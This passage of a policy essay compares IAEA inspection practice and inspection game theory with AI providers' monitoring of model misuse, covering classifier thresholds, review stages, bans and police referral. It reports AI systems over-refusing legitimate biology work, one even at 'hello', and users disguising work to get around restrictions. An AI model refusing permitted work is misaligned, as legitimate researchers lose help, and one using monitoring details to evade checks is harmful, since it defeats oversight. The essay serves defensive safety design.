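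Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a provider needs this kind of check because it often cannot tell from the text of a request whether the request is harmful. A question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine developer or from someone trying to evade immunity. Users can invent a reassuring explanation more easily than they can fake a biosafety certificate.

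Under his proposal, the provider sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and decides what proof users must give for each. Basic knowledge stays open to everyone, moderately risky topics require an identity check, and the riskiest require a professional certificate. Existing services can check an identity for less than $2, so checking 500,000 people would cost under $1 million. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. But as with false alarms, that average doesn't show how heavy the burden would be on a microbiologist.

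Verification also links a person's name to their questions, so a leak or a government demand could expose unpublished research or private health worries. Certificates differ between countries, and a legitimate researcher may be unable to get the right one. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such researchers, which brings back some of the staff costs. Verification cannot exclude a qualified scientist who intends harm, so the provider still has to monitor the people it admits.

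Anthropic already has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology.

### The rates that providers publish

The most detailed published rates are Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier version of the same safeguards raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about 19 additional refusals. The safeguards also required 23.7% more computation. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that the newer system refused 0.05% of real requests.

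The improvement is probably smaller than it appears, because the first rate is per conversation and the second is per request. If a conversation contained five requests, a rate of 0.05% per request could mean up to 0.25% per conversation. The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, so it is not strictly a false alarm rate, though most of the refusals are presumably false alarms or borderline cases because attackers are so rare.

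Such low averages did not last when the company released a more capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months.

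In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still passed to the weaker model. The 85% figure is hard to use without the starting rate, since it could mean a fall from 10% to 1.5% of requests or from 1% to 0.15%. Anthropic still advises against using its Fable models, including the newer Fable 5.2, for professional biology research.

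Other safeguards involve the same trade-off. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a stricter cyberattack classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Complaints from scientists show that some users get far more false alarms than average. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a research institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model at the start of essentially every session on his account, a false alarm rate close to 100%. One of those sessions contained only the word "hello", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

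bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small comparison by two researchers. They asked several models about a laboratory method that helps doctors find microbes in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four models with freely downloadable weights all answered. The molecular biologist who had written the question gave the best open models 85% and Opus 5 75%. One question cannot establish a refusal rate, but it shows how a false alarm can send a legitimate scientist to a model that nobody monitors.

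Providers can reduce false alarms by using what they know about an account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working to include "account trust signals" in its checks. This should help established users, though a patient attacker could build up a good record first. Providers also have to keep people's conversations to look at patterns over time. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* says Anthropic requires requests to Fable to be kept for 30 days to detect misuse.

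### Alarms that stay unresolved

At Tokai, inspectors could in principle settle the matter by opening the gloveboxes and weighing the contents, whereas an AI provider usually cannot inspect the user's laboratory.

Anthropic had this problem with the suspected biological misuse it disclosed in September 2026. McPhillips reported for CNN that the company reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts. It described five cases in detail, in which users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate but shut it down anyway.

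A provider therefore cannot count its false alarms exactly, even after investigating them, but it can count how many accounts each stage flagged, how many of those the next stage cleared, and how many cases remained uncertain. It can also estimate its false alarm rate, α, by running its checks on accounts it has good reason to trust, such as those of verified university laboratories. It should report the estimate for biologists separately from the estimate for everyone else.

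The IAEA's practice of fixing α in advance is worth copying because it stops a provider from adjusting the threshold after seeing whom it would flag. A provider would do better to derive its own α for each stage from the number of innocent people it is willing to investigate, block or ban each year than to adopt the IAEA's value of 1%.

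## Judging whether the risk of being caught deters

Detection and false alarm probabilities measure how often monitoring catches people who break the rules and how often it wrongly flags people who don't. The IAEA also wants the risk of early detection to deter governments from breaking the rules. Whether it does depends on what a government expects to gain from a violation and to lose if inspectors discover it.

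Game theorists have studied whether the risk of being caught deters violations since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys this work. In an inspection game, the inspector lacks the resources to check everything, and the inspected party may profit from a violation and will plan it with the inspector's methods in mind.

### When compliance pays

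Let the payoff for following the rules be zero. A government that commits a violation gains g if inspectors miss it and loses c if they detect it. The loss includes sanctions, embarrassment and wasted effort. With a detection probability of 1 − β, the expected payoff from a violation is:

β × g − (1 − β) × c

Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, use this expression to compare the routes by which a state could obtain weapon material. Compliance is at least as good as a violation when the expression is zero or less, which means that:

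1 − β ≥ g / (g + c)

The examples in the table are guesses about who might fall into each group.

| Loss if detected | Detection probability needed | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| c = 9g | 10% | A government that depends on trade and alliances |
| c = g | 50% | A criminal who fears prison about as much as he wants the money |
| c = 0.1g | 91% | An AI user who would lose only an account |

The 90% that the IAEA often plans for is much more than enough in the first case and slightly too little in the third.

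Only the ratio of c to g matters, but an inspector rarely knows it. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) warn that in many applications people can estimate these gains and losses only very roughly or not at all. They also recall that IAEA administrators once wanted a single detection probability for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

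Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective only if it leads the inspected party to comply. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* uses the term for the IAEA's ability to detect violations, and leaves it to other governments to respond to them. By NTI's definition, a system with 90% detection can be effective even when c is 0.1g and the inspected party violates anyway. An AI provider that calls its monitoring effective should say whether it means that the monitoring detects misuse or that it deters misuse.

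The gain also varies between routes. Listner and colleagues give the most attractive route a gain of 1 and reduce the gain for routes that are harder, slower or more expensive. If deterring use of the most attractive route requires a 50% chance of detection, a route with half the gain requires only 33%, so an inspector can spend less on checking it.

False alarms make compliance less attractive, because they punish people who followed the rules. If a false alarm costs an innocent party f and occurs with probability α, the condition becomes:

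1 − β ≥ (g + α × f) / (g + c)

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) derives an equivalent condition for inspectors who cannot avoid false alarms. Suppose c equals g and a false accusation hurts as much as a correct one. An α of 1% then raises the required detection probability only from 50% to 50.5%. But if a provider wrongly suspended half of all honest virologists, it would need a detection probability of 75% to deter misuse. If it suspended all of them, the threat of suspension would give virologists no reason to comply.

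Earlier detection can deter even when the violator is certain to be caught eventually. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, a violator gains a fixed amount for every quarter of a year it stays undetected, and inspectors always discover the violation at the end of the year. Without an earlier inspection, a violation can last four quarters, so the penalty has to exceed four quarters' gains to deter it. Inspectors can shorten this by adding one inspection at the end of the first, second or third quarter, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If this inspection never misses, a violation lasts at most 11/6 quarters (five and a half months) on average, whenever it starts, so a penalty just above 11/6 quarters' gains is enough.

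### Why inspectors announce their policy

If every government complied, an inspector could save money by skipping inspections. Governments would eventually notice, and some would start to cheat. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, each has to act at random so that the other cannot exploit a fixed plan.

A made-up example shows how much the inspector loses as a result. The inspector loses 1 unit for each inspection, which always reveals a violation if there is one. The inspector loses 100 units if a violation goes unnoticed and 20 if an inspection reveals it, because even a detected violation is a failure. As before, the example assumes that c equals g.

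In the resulting equilibrium, the inspector inspects half the time and the other party violates 1.25% of the time. The inspector loses 1.25 units on average whether or not it inspects. If it instead announces that it will inspect slightly more than half the time, and the other party believes it, the other party does better by complying. The inspector's average loss then falls to about 0.5 units, all of it from carrying out inspections.

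Without a commitment, a harsher penalty does not reduce violations in this game. If c rises to 9g, the inspector needs to inspect only 10% of the time and cuts back to that level, so the violation rate stays at 1.25%. *Endogenous Detection* (Spengler, 2012) attributes this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis. With a commitment, the higher penalty helps by lowering the inspector's loss to about 0.1 units.

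An inspector's announced strategy has to be believable, since an inspector who finds nothing year after year will be tempted to stop looking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who decides when to inspect by using a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose probabilities others can verify. Avenhaus and Krieger note that an inspector can openly announce a strategy and stick to it, whereas a party that intends to violate cannot. They add that where false alarms are unavoidable, an announced policy may produce compliance that an unannounced one would not.

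Commitment has its own drawbacks. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, and the other party complies only until the inspections run out. An AI provider should therefore not let users learn that its reviewers have reached their limit for the month. Leshem points out in *Commitment versus Flexibility* that committing to strict, uniform enforcement deters polluters but leads to more enforcement than is otherwise worthwhile. A provider that promises to investigate every alarm of a certain kind has to keep doing so even when almost all of them are false.

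### What to publish and what to keep secret

The inspector in these games announces the probability of an inspection but not its date. An AI provider could likewise disclose how likely it is to check for misuse but not when it will check.

| Information | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and penalties | Yes | A penalty that nobody has heard of deters nobody |
| Share of requests that staff check at random | Yes | Users learn that no disguise removes all risk |
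| Which requests staff will check | No | Users could behave well only when someone is watching |
| Score at which a classifier raises an alarm | No | Users could stay just below it |
| Number of bans and referrals to the police | Yes | Users can see that the provider carries out its threats |
| Specific weaknesses in the monitors | Only to trusted outside experts | Attackers could exploit them before the provider repairs them |

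According to the Belfer Center paper, there is controversy over how much the IAEA should reveal to build confidence in its methods and how much it should keep confidential so that the states it inspects continue to cooperate. An AI provider has a similar duty of confidentiality to its customers, most of whom are innocent.

Publicity matters because people respond to the risk they perceive. Carlson argues that safeguards must look effective as well as be effective. This gives a provider with weak monitoring an incentive not to publish its real detection probability. If that probability is 20% but most attackers believe it is 60%, publishing it would encourage those who would be deterred by a 60% risk but not by a 20% risk.

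Exaggerating the detection probability is still a poor solution, because governments and customers would rely on protection that does not exist, and skilled attackers could discover the truth by testing the service. The provider could instead give the exact figure to a regulator or outside auditor and tell the public what type of misuse it covers and whether it met the goal.

### Whether the risk has deterred states

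A modest detection probability can plausibly deter a government, because most governments have a lot to lose. A government that is caught can lose trade, aid and allies, and may be attacked. Getting caught also makes a second attempt harder. Von Stengel's game ends with the first detected violation, partly because an exposed violator may come under much tighter surveillance. A government that expects to want a secret programme for decades therefore risks its future options as well as the current project.

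Because inspections also reassure a country about its neighbours, they reduce g while c stays the same.

The overall record is encouraging. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that only North Korea had left the treaty in its first 50 years. No country had produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The paper cites Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who argue that the treaty gives states more to lose by cheating because it reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing.

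If 180 governments comply, an observer cannot tell how many considered building a nuclear weapon and decided that the risk of being caught was too high. Many never wanted one, and others relied on an ally's weapons or could not afford their own. Countries without nuclear ambitions are also more willing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a simple comparison of members with non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect.

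The risk of being caught did not deter some governments. The Belfer Center paper discusses Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria, and infers that the violators did not consider the risk of detection high enough. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds little evidence that the agency has prevented diversion in time. In the four most prominent recent cases he examined, the agency appeared to formally meet its timeliness goals while the countries carried on illegal activities. Meeting a goal for declared material does little to deter a government whose programme does not use that material.

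A state may also expect to go unpunished for a violation that inspectors have detected. Kaplow (2015) describes enforcement by security institutions as selective, because other states punish some violations and overlook others. Kaplow argues that those states judge the violator partly by which related treaties it has joined.

Suppose c is 9g, so a 10% chance of detection would be just enough to deter a state if punishment always followed. If other governments act on only half of the violations they learn of, and the state otherwise keeps what it gained, the required detection probability doubles to 20%. If they act on only one in ten, it rises to 100%.

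Leaving the treaty is another way for a state to accept the consequences of being caught. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park defend the treaty's record on North Korea, even though deterrence failed there, because inspections exposed the violations and gave other countries a legitimate basis for responding. They acknowledge that this could not prevent North Korea from withdrawing or building weapons.

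This evidence supports the view that the treaty and its inspections have discouraged some governments from seeking nuclear weapons. It does not show that the IAEA needs a 90% detection probability or that 50% would have deterred less, and no government has disclosed how low the probability would have to be for it to cheat.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

An AI provider mostly has to deter people, not governments. Economic theory suggests that a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. In an example from FindLaw, an act causes $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect it 25% of the time. With a $4,000 fine, the expected penalty is $1,000, which equals the harm. By the same reasoning, a provider that catches only one attacker in ten could compensate with a very harsh penalty.

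*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 review of research on crime by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does. The chance of being caught seems to matter most, and making long prison sentences even longer has little additional effect.

In a natural experiment in Buenos Aires, car thieves responded strongly to the risk of being caught, but only where they could see it. After terrorists bombed a Jewish community centre there in 1994, Argentina's federal government put police guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the country. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car theft fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks but hardly changed one or two blocks away.

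Mild penalties do not always deter, even when they are certain. A probation programme in Hawaii imposed a short jail stay for every failed drug test or missed appointment, and a 2009 evaluation found large reductions in drug use and new arrests. A later trial at four sites on the US mainland did not reproduce these benefits overall. An account ban is also mild, so a provider should not assume that it will deter misuse just because it is prompt.

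Two studies of online crime are closer to the AI case. In a 2014 study, David Maimon and colleagues set up decoy computers and showed some intruders a warning that the system was monitored. The warning did not reduce the number of intrusions, but it shortened them. Ben Collier and colleagues examined services that sell attacks on websites. When Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements saying that using these services was illegal, the growth in attacks on British targets levelled off while attacks in the United States kept rising. The advertisements reached mostly young customers, who may not have realised how seriously the police took the matter.

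These studies involve car thieves, people on probation and novice hackers. They are weak evidence about the users a provider worries about most, because someone trying to kill thousands of people may be much less sensitive to punishment.

### Fear of failure

A terrorist who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear prison, but he may still care whether the attack works. Failure wastes money and recruits, exposes other members of his group and makes the group look incompetent. Monitoring can therefore influence people who do not mind the punishment.

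A group that fears failure calculates differently from one that fears punishment. Suppose a group does not care about punishment and has another plan worth 40% as much to it as a successful attack with an AI model's help. It will prefer the other plan once the chance of detection exceeds 60%. With no other plan, it may keep trying at any detection probability below 100%, because a small chance of success is better than none.

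The first group has changed its method but has not given up, so the benefit depends on what it does instead. Many lives could be saved if the group switches from a biological weapon to a much less destructive attack, but there might be no benefit if it only switches to a competitor's AI model.

In a 1993 study of terrorism, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but attackers turned to other kinds of hostage-taking. The detectors made hijacking less likely to succeed but didn't change the attackers' aims.

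Punishment alone can also backfire. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte studied six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in the risk of new attacks. They found more support for backlash, in which harsh measures provoke further violence, than for deterrence. An account ban is hardly comparable to internment, one of the six measures, but the finding is a reason not to assume that tougher penalties always reduce attacks.

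Fear of failure can stop a plot, as it did with Iyman Faris, an Ohio truck driver who worked for al-Qaeda. He scouted the Brooklyn Bridge as a target and concluded that its security and structure made success unlikely. According to US prosecutors, he reported in code that "the weather is too hot". He had not yet been arrested, and nothing suggests that the threat of a longer prison sentence would have made a difference.

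Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, was more persistent. It tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and turned to the nerve agent sarin when that failed. On 1 January 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin breakdown products near the cult's compound. Its leaders feared a raid and had most of their stock destroyed.

Aum Shinrikyo did not abandon violence. In March 1995, expecting the police within days, members hurriedly made a new, impure batch of sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. The risk of discovery probably made the attack smaller, but it also helped bring it forward. An AI provider that warns a dangerous user before anyone is ready to intervene could cause the same reaction.

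### Which attackers an AI provider could move

Monitoring will affect attackers differently depending on what they want and what they can lose. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Type of user | Fear of punishment | Fear of failure | Likely response to monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious or impulsive person | Fairly strong if a warning is visible | Weak, because little effort is at stake | Often stops |
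| Scientist with a career to protect | Strong if the provider knows the person's name | Moderate | May stop, or work without AI |
| Criminal seeking money | Moderate | Strong, because failure costs money | Moves to an easier crime or service |
| Organised terrorist group | Weak among committed members | Often strong | Changes method or hides better |
| Suicidal lone attacker | Very weak | Varies | May continue unless something blocks the way |
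| Team working for a government | Weak if its government protects it | Moderate | Uses other accounts or its own model |

Identity checks should strengthen the threat of punishment. If an anonymous user stands to lose only an account worth 0.1g, the provider needs a 91% chance of detecting misuse to deter it. If the account carries a verified name and misuse could lead to a police investigation, c might rise to g, and a 50% chance would be enough. A stolen identity removes this advantage, because the investigation would begin with the wrong person.

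A provider can make users more afraid of failing, even without knowing who they are, by sometimes withholding help halfway through a long project. This matters most to groups that have to commit people and money before they know whether the model will answer their last question, and little to someone who can easily try again with a new account.

There is very little public evidence on whether bans or monitoring deter AI misuse. The number of banned accounts shows that a provider acts, but not how many people gave up or how many came back under another name. Some users in the suspected biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 had disguised their work, so they evidently expected some controls and tried anyway. However, a company can describe only the people it detected, so its disclosures would leave out those who decided not to try.

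Providers could collect better evidence by showing a warning about monitoring to a random half of the accounts that trigger a low-level alarm, then comparing how many in each half make further suspicious requests. They would also have to check whether users had stopped or had only learned to phrase their requests more carefully. They should leave out accounts that look seriously dangerous, since a warning could prompt those users to hide their activity or speed it up.

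Until a provider has such evidence for skilled adversaries, it should set its detection target as if monitoring deterred nobody. Suppose there are 20 campaigns a year, half by careless adversaries whom the monitors almost always catch and half by skilled ones whom they catch 39% of the time, as in the earlier example. About six campaigns escape detection. If monitoring deterred all the careless adversaries, the number of campaigns would halve, but about six would still escape.

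## Stopping the attempt once it is detected

If monitoring deters nobody, it prevents harm only when someone acts on an alarm in time. The IAEA cannot do this itself. It reports its findings to governments, which decide how to respond.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, the Board must call on the state to correct the violation. It must also report the violation to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

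If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can stop the agency's technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied through the agency, and suspend the state's membership rights. None of this would stop a state that has its own uranium and plants. Only the Security Council can authorise the use of force or impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

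Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can go to the Security Council without proof of a diversion if the agency is unable to verify that nothing has been diverted. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, which protects against hasty accusations but gives a state that has diverted material more time.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over its failure since 2019 to explain uranium particles at undeclared sites (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The agency had concluded that these sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s.

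The Board also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. But it put off deciding when to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, 11 countries abstained and two did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

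Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. The whole stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

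The IAEA reminded Iran in a letter of 30 July 2025 that the agency's timeliness goal for this material is one month, according to its November 2025 report of the same title. The table shows how long the stock had gone without verification at each later step.

| Date | Event | Months without verification |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Bombing begins and inspections stop | 0 |
| 30 July 2025 | The agency tells Iran that verification is overdue | 1.5 |
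| 12 November 2025 | The Director General calls verification "long overdue" | 5 |
| 10 June 2026 | The Board regrets that Iran has still not complied | 12 |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 15 |
| 13 November 2026 | The agency reports that it still cannot verify the stock | 17 |

The Board's referral came about 65 weeks after the inspections stopped. The IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state needs one to three weeks to turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal components. Iran was probably not fully prepared, since the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants. But if it had been, it could have finished the components more than a year before the referral.

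In the meantime, the agency negotiated and wrote letters. In September 2025 it agreed with Iran on procedures for resuming inspections, and Iran allowed some visits to undamaged sites. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution. In February 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not let its inspectors in.

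The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Since then, the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, and in June it reported that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" anywhere else in Iran. It does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on the day of the non-compliance finding, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

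Reporting Iran to the Security Council required a separate resolution from the one that found it in non-compliance, as Murphy (2026) explains in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the referral resolution, and the Board adopted it by 23 votes to three. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four countries described the referral as a mandatory step that the Board had postponed for more than a year to give Iran further chances to comply.

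Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any Security Council action, so sanctions are unlikely, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Board's previous referral of Iran, in 2006, had more effect. The council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The council suspended those sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, and they came back into force in 2025. Whether a referral produces a response therefore depends on whether the permanent members agree.

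At a Security Council meeting in October, the Director General asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The council debated Iran's nuclear programme again on 7 December, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). That was almost 18 months after the inspections stopped.

Iran says it cannot safely give inspectors access to bombed sites, and the Associated Press reports that Iran will not discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack. The four Western governments reply that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Whoever is right, the attacks damaged Iran's programme but also caused the agency to lose track of the uranium.

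Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, supports an international body that would inspect large data centres. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway. He also notes that the 2015 deal tried to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon so that governments would have time to negotiate. He thinks the equivalent interval for AI could conceivably be hours or even minutes, though he is unsure.

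An AI provider can cut off a user without a vote, so it can act much faster than the IAEA. But once a user has collected enough answers, only the police or another authority can stop the project, and the provider depends on them much as the IAEA depends on governments.

### Rules against theft and sabotage

Governments also protect nuclear material against thieves and saboteurs, which specialists call physical protection. The IAEA publishes recommendations for it, but each country is responsible for its own sites. Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia National Laboratories describes the standard method in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001). Under this method, an alarm counts only if the guards can arrive before the intruder finishes.

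The table gives invented figures for a thief who wants to steal material from a vault.

| Where a sensor might detect the thief | Chance of an alarm | Time the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 90% | 8 minutes |
| Building door | 80% | 6 minutes |
| Vault door | 95% | 3 minutes |
| Fence on the way out | 99% | 1 minute |

If the guards need five minutes to arrive, only alarms at the outer fence and the building door give them enough time. If the sensors work independently, the chance of interrupting the thief is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 98%. If the guards need seven minutes, the chance falls to 90%, because only an alarm at the outer fence is early enough. If they need nine minutes, the chance is zero, even though at least one sensor will almost certainly raise an alarm.

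Designers then multiply this figure by the chance that the guards defeat the intruder. If that chance is 90%, the 98% falls to 88%.

The plant can also slow the thief down. If the vault door took three minutes longer to open, the guards who need seven minutes would again have a 98% chance of interrupting the thief. Misuse safeguards that only delay a user are valuable for the same reason, if someone uses the extra time to intervene.

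The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants in the United States, also requires them to detect when material goes missing from the inside (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 74). Plants that hold the most sensitive material must be able to detect the loss of "five formula kilograms", which means 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium. These amounts are a fifth and a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantities for those materials.

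The deadlines in the table come from the 2025 edition. In May 2025, the government ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, so the deadlines may change. "Easily carried" is shorthand for material that can be used directly in a weapon and that one person could take away without attracting attention.

| Where the material is | Required detection probability | Deadline if easily carried | Deadline for other material |
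|---|---|---|---|
| In processing equipment | 95% | 3 working days | 7 days |
| In separate items in a vault | 99% | 30 days | 60 days |
| In separate items elsewhere in the secured processing area | 99% | 3 working days | 7 days |

The deadline is longer for vaults, presumably because locks and guards already make theft from them difficult. For easily carried material outside a vault, the deadline is about a tenth of the IAEA's one month, even though the operator must detect a much smaller amount. The operator can meet it because its staff are at the plant every day, whereas IAEA inspectors only visit.

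Part 74 also requires the operator to find the cause of an alarm within a period the NRC has approved in advance. If it cannot, it must tell the NRC within 24 hours, or on the next working day after a weekend or holiday. If the apparent sudden loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the operator normally has to stop the related processing while it investigates. It must report an actual loss or theft within an hour of discovering it.

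### Whether these rules are a closer model for AI

The rules against theft address a problem similar to an AI provider's. They are aimed at individuals and small groups, who may be unknown to the operator. The operator controls the site and can act without the intruder's consent. It is responsible for both detection and response, so an alarm that comes too late does not count as a success.

Unlike a general AI service, which accepts almost anyone, a nuclear plant checks its workers' backgrounds before letting them near sensitive material. If police catch a thief on the road, they can return the plutonium, and one purpose of the Part 74 rules is to produce information that helps them do so, but nobody can recover an answer once an AI has given it. Guards can also detain an intruder, whereas a provider can only withdraw its own service.

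A separate biology service with verified users would remove much of the first difference, because its operator would have a list of the people admitted and some knowledge of why they were there, as a plant operator does. The difference in recovery is harder to remove, and it makes the slower Part 74 deadlines a poor fit for AI. Police may still be able to recover stolen uranium before anyone uses it if the theft is detected after 30 days, but detecting dangerous advice that late may only help to identify the person who received it.

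The rules against theft are the closer precedent for deciding how quickly to respond to a user, but the IAEA remains the better model for checking the provider itself. A plant operator answers to the NRC, which approves its plans and inspects its work. An AI provider also needs an outside check if it sets its own deadlines, investigates its own alarms and loses money when it bans customers.

### Blocking, pausing and banning

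The fastest response is to block an answer before the user sees it. This is also the only response that works when a single answer is enough to cause serious harm. The provider can do this without knowing who the user is or being sure of their intentions, and an innocent person blocked by mistake loses one answer.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest in the Redwood Research essay that a provider could block far more requests than its staff can read. For example, staff might read the most suspicious 0.2%, while the system refuses the most suspicious 2% or passes them to a model too weak to help much. On a service with a million requests a day, staff would read 2,000 and the system would refuse or redirect 20,000. But each refusal shows an attacker which wording failed, so the provider also has to look for people who keep rewording the same request.

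Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose that the provider pause an account when several of its requests are waiting for review, to prevent further harm while staff catch up. The table shows how the delay affects the chance of stopping a user before their last request. It assumes that the user sends ten harmful requests a day and that the provider has an independent 5% chance of catching each one.

| Time from alarm to action | Campaign of 100 requests | Campaign of 30 requests |
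|---|---|---|
| None (automatic pause) | 99.4% | 79% |
| 1 day | 99% | 64% |
| 2 days | 98% | 40% |
| 5 days | 92% | 0% |

A delay of a day or two makes little difference for the long campaign, but for the short one it matters more than a moderate improvement in the monitors. With a two-day delay, the provider would have to raise its chance of catching each request from 5% to about 14% to get back to 79%.

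Pauses also affect innocent users. In the earlier example of staged review, about 12,000 innocent accounts a week reached human reviewers. If the provider paused each one for two days, innocent users would lose a total of 24,000 days of service a week. The provider could reduce this loss by pausing only biology questions, or by pausing an account only after a reviewer has taken a first look.

A ban is appropriate when staff have found good evidence of misuse. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would permanently ban anyone who sought help with bioterrorism or tried to jailbreak the model, and would consider suing them for breach of contract. They would also consider banning the person's close associates, at least temporarily, and checking later applicants for links to banned users. Banning associates could stop a group from continuing under another member's name, but it would punish innocent colleagues.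 Suspending associates' access while staff check the connection seems fairer.

After a ban, the provider may be unable to monitor the activity it wanted to stop, as happened to the IAEA after the strikes on Iran. The user may open another account, move to a competitor or run a model on their own computer. If police are already investigating, they may prefer the provider to keep the account open and block only the dangerous answers. This is risky if the blocking is unreliable, so the provider should agree with the police in advance on who decides whether an account stays open and for how long.

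### Telling the police

A provider cannot search a house or arrest anyone, so it has to pass the most serious cases to the police. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would refer a user to the FBI whenever human reviewers found evidence of bioterrorism.

Earlier referral puts more innocent people under investigation. In the staged-review example, 321 accounts a week remained under suspicion after the trained reviewer's check, and 240 of them belonged to innocent users. After a specialist had spent a day on each case, 89 remained, 12 of them innocent. Referring cases before the specialist's review would save time, but three-quarters of the people referred would be innocent, compared with about one in seven after it.

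Waiting for strong evidence can also go wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada after its systems flagged the account for violent content. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that staff had discussed whether to alert the police. The company decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. About eight months after the ban, in February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

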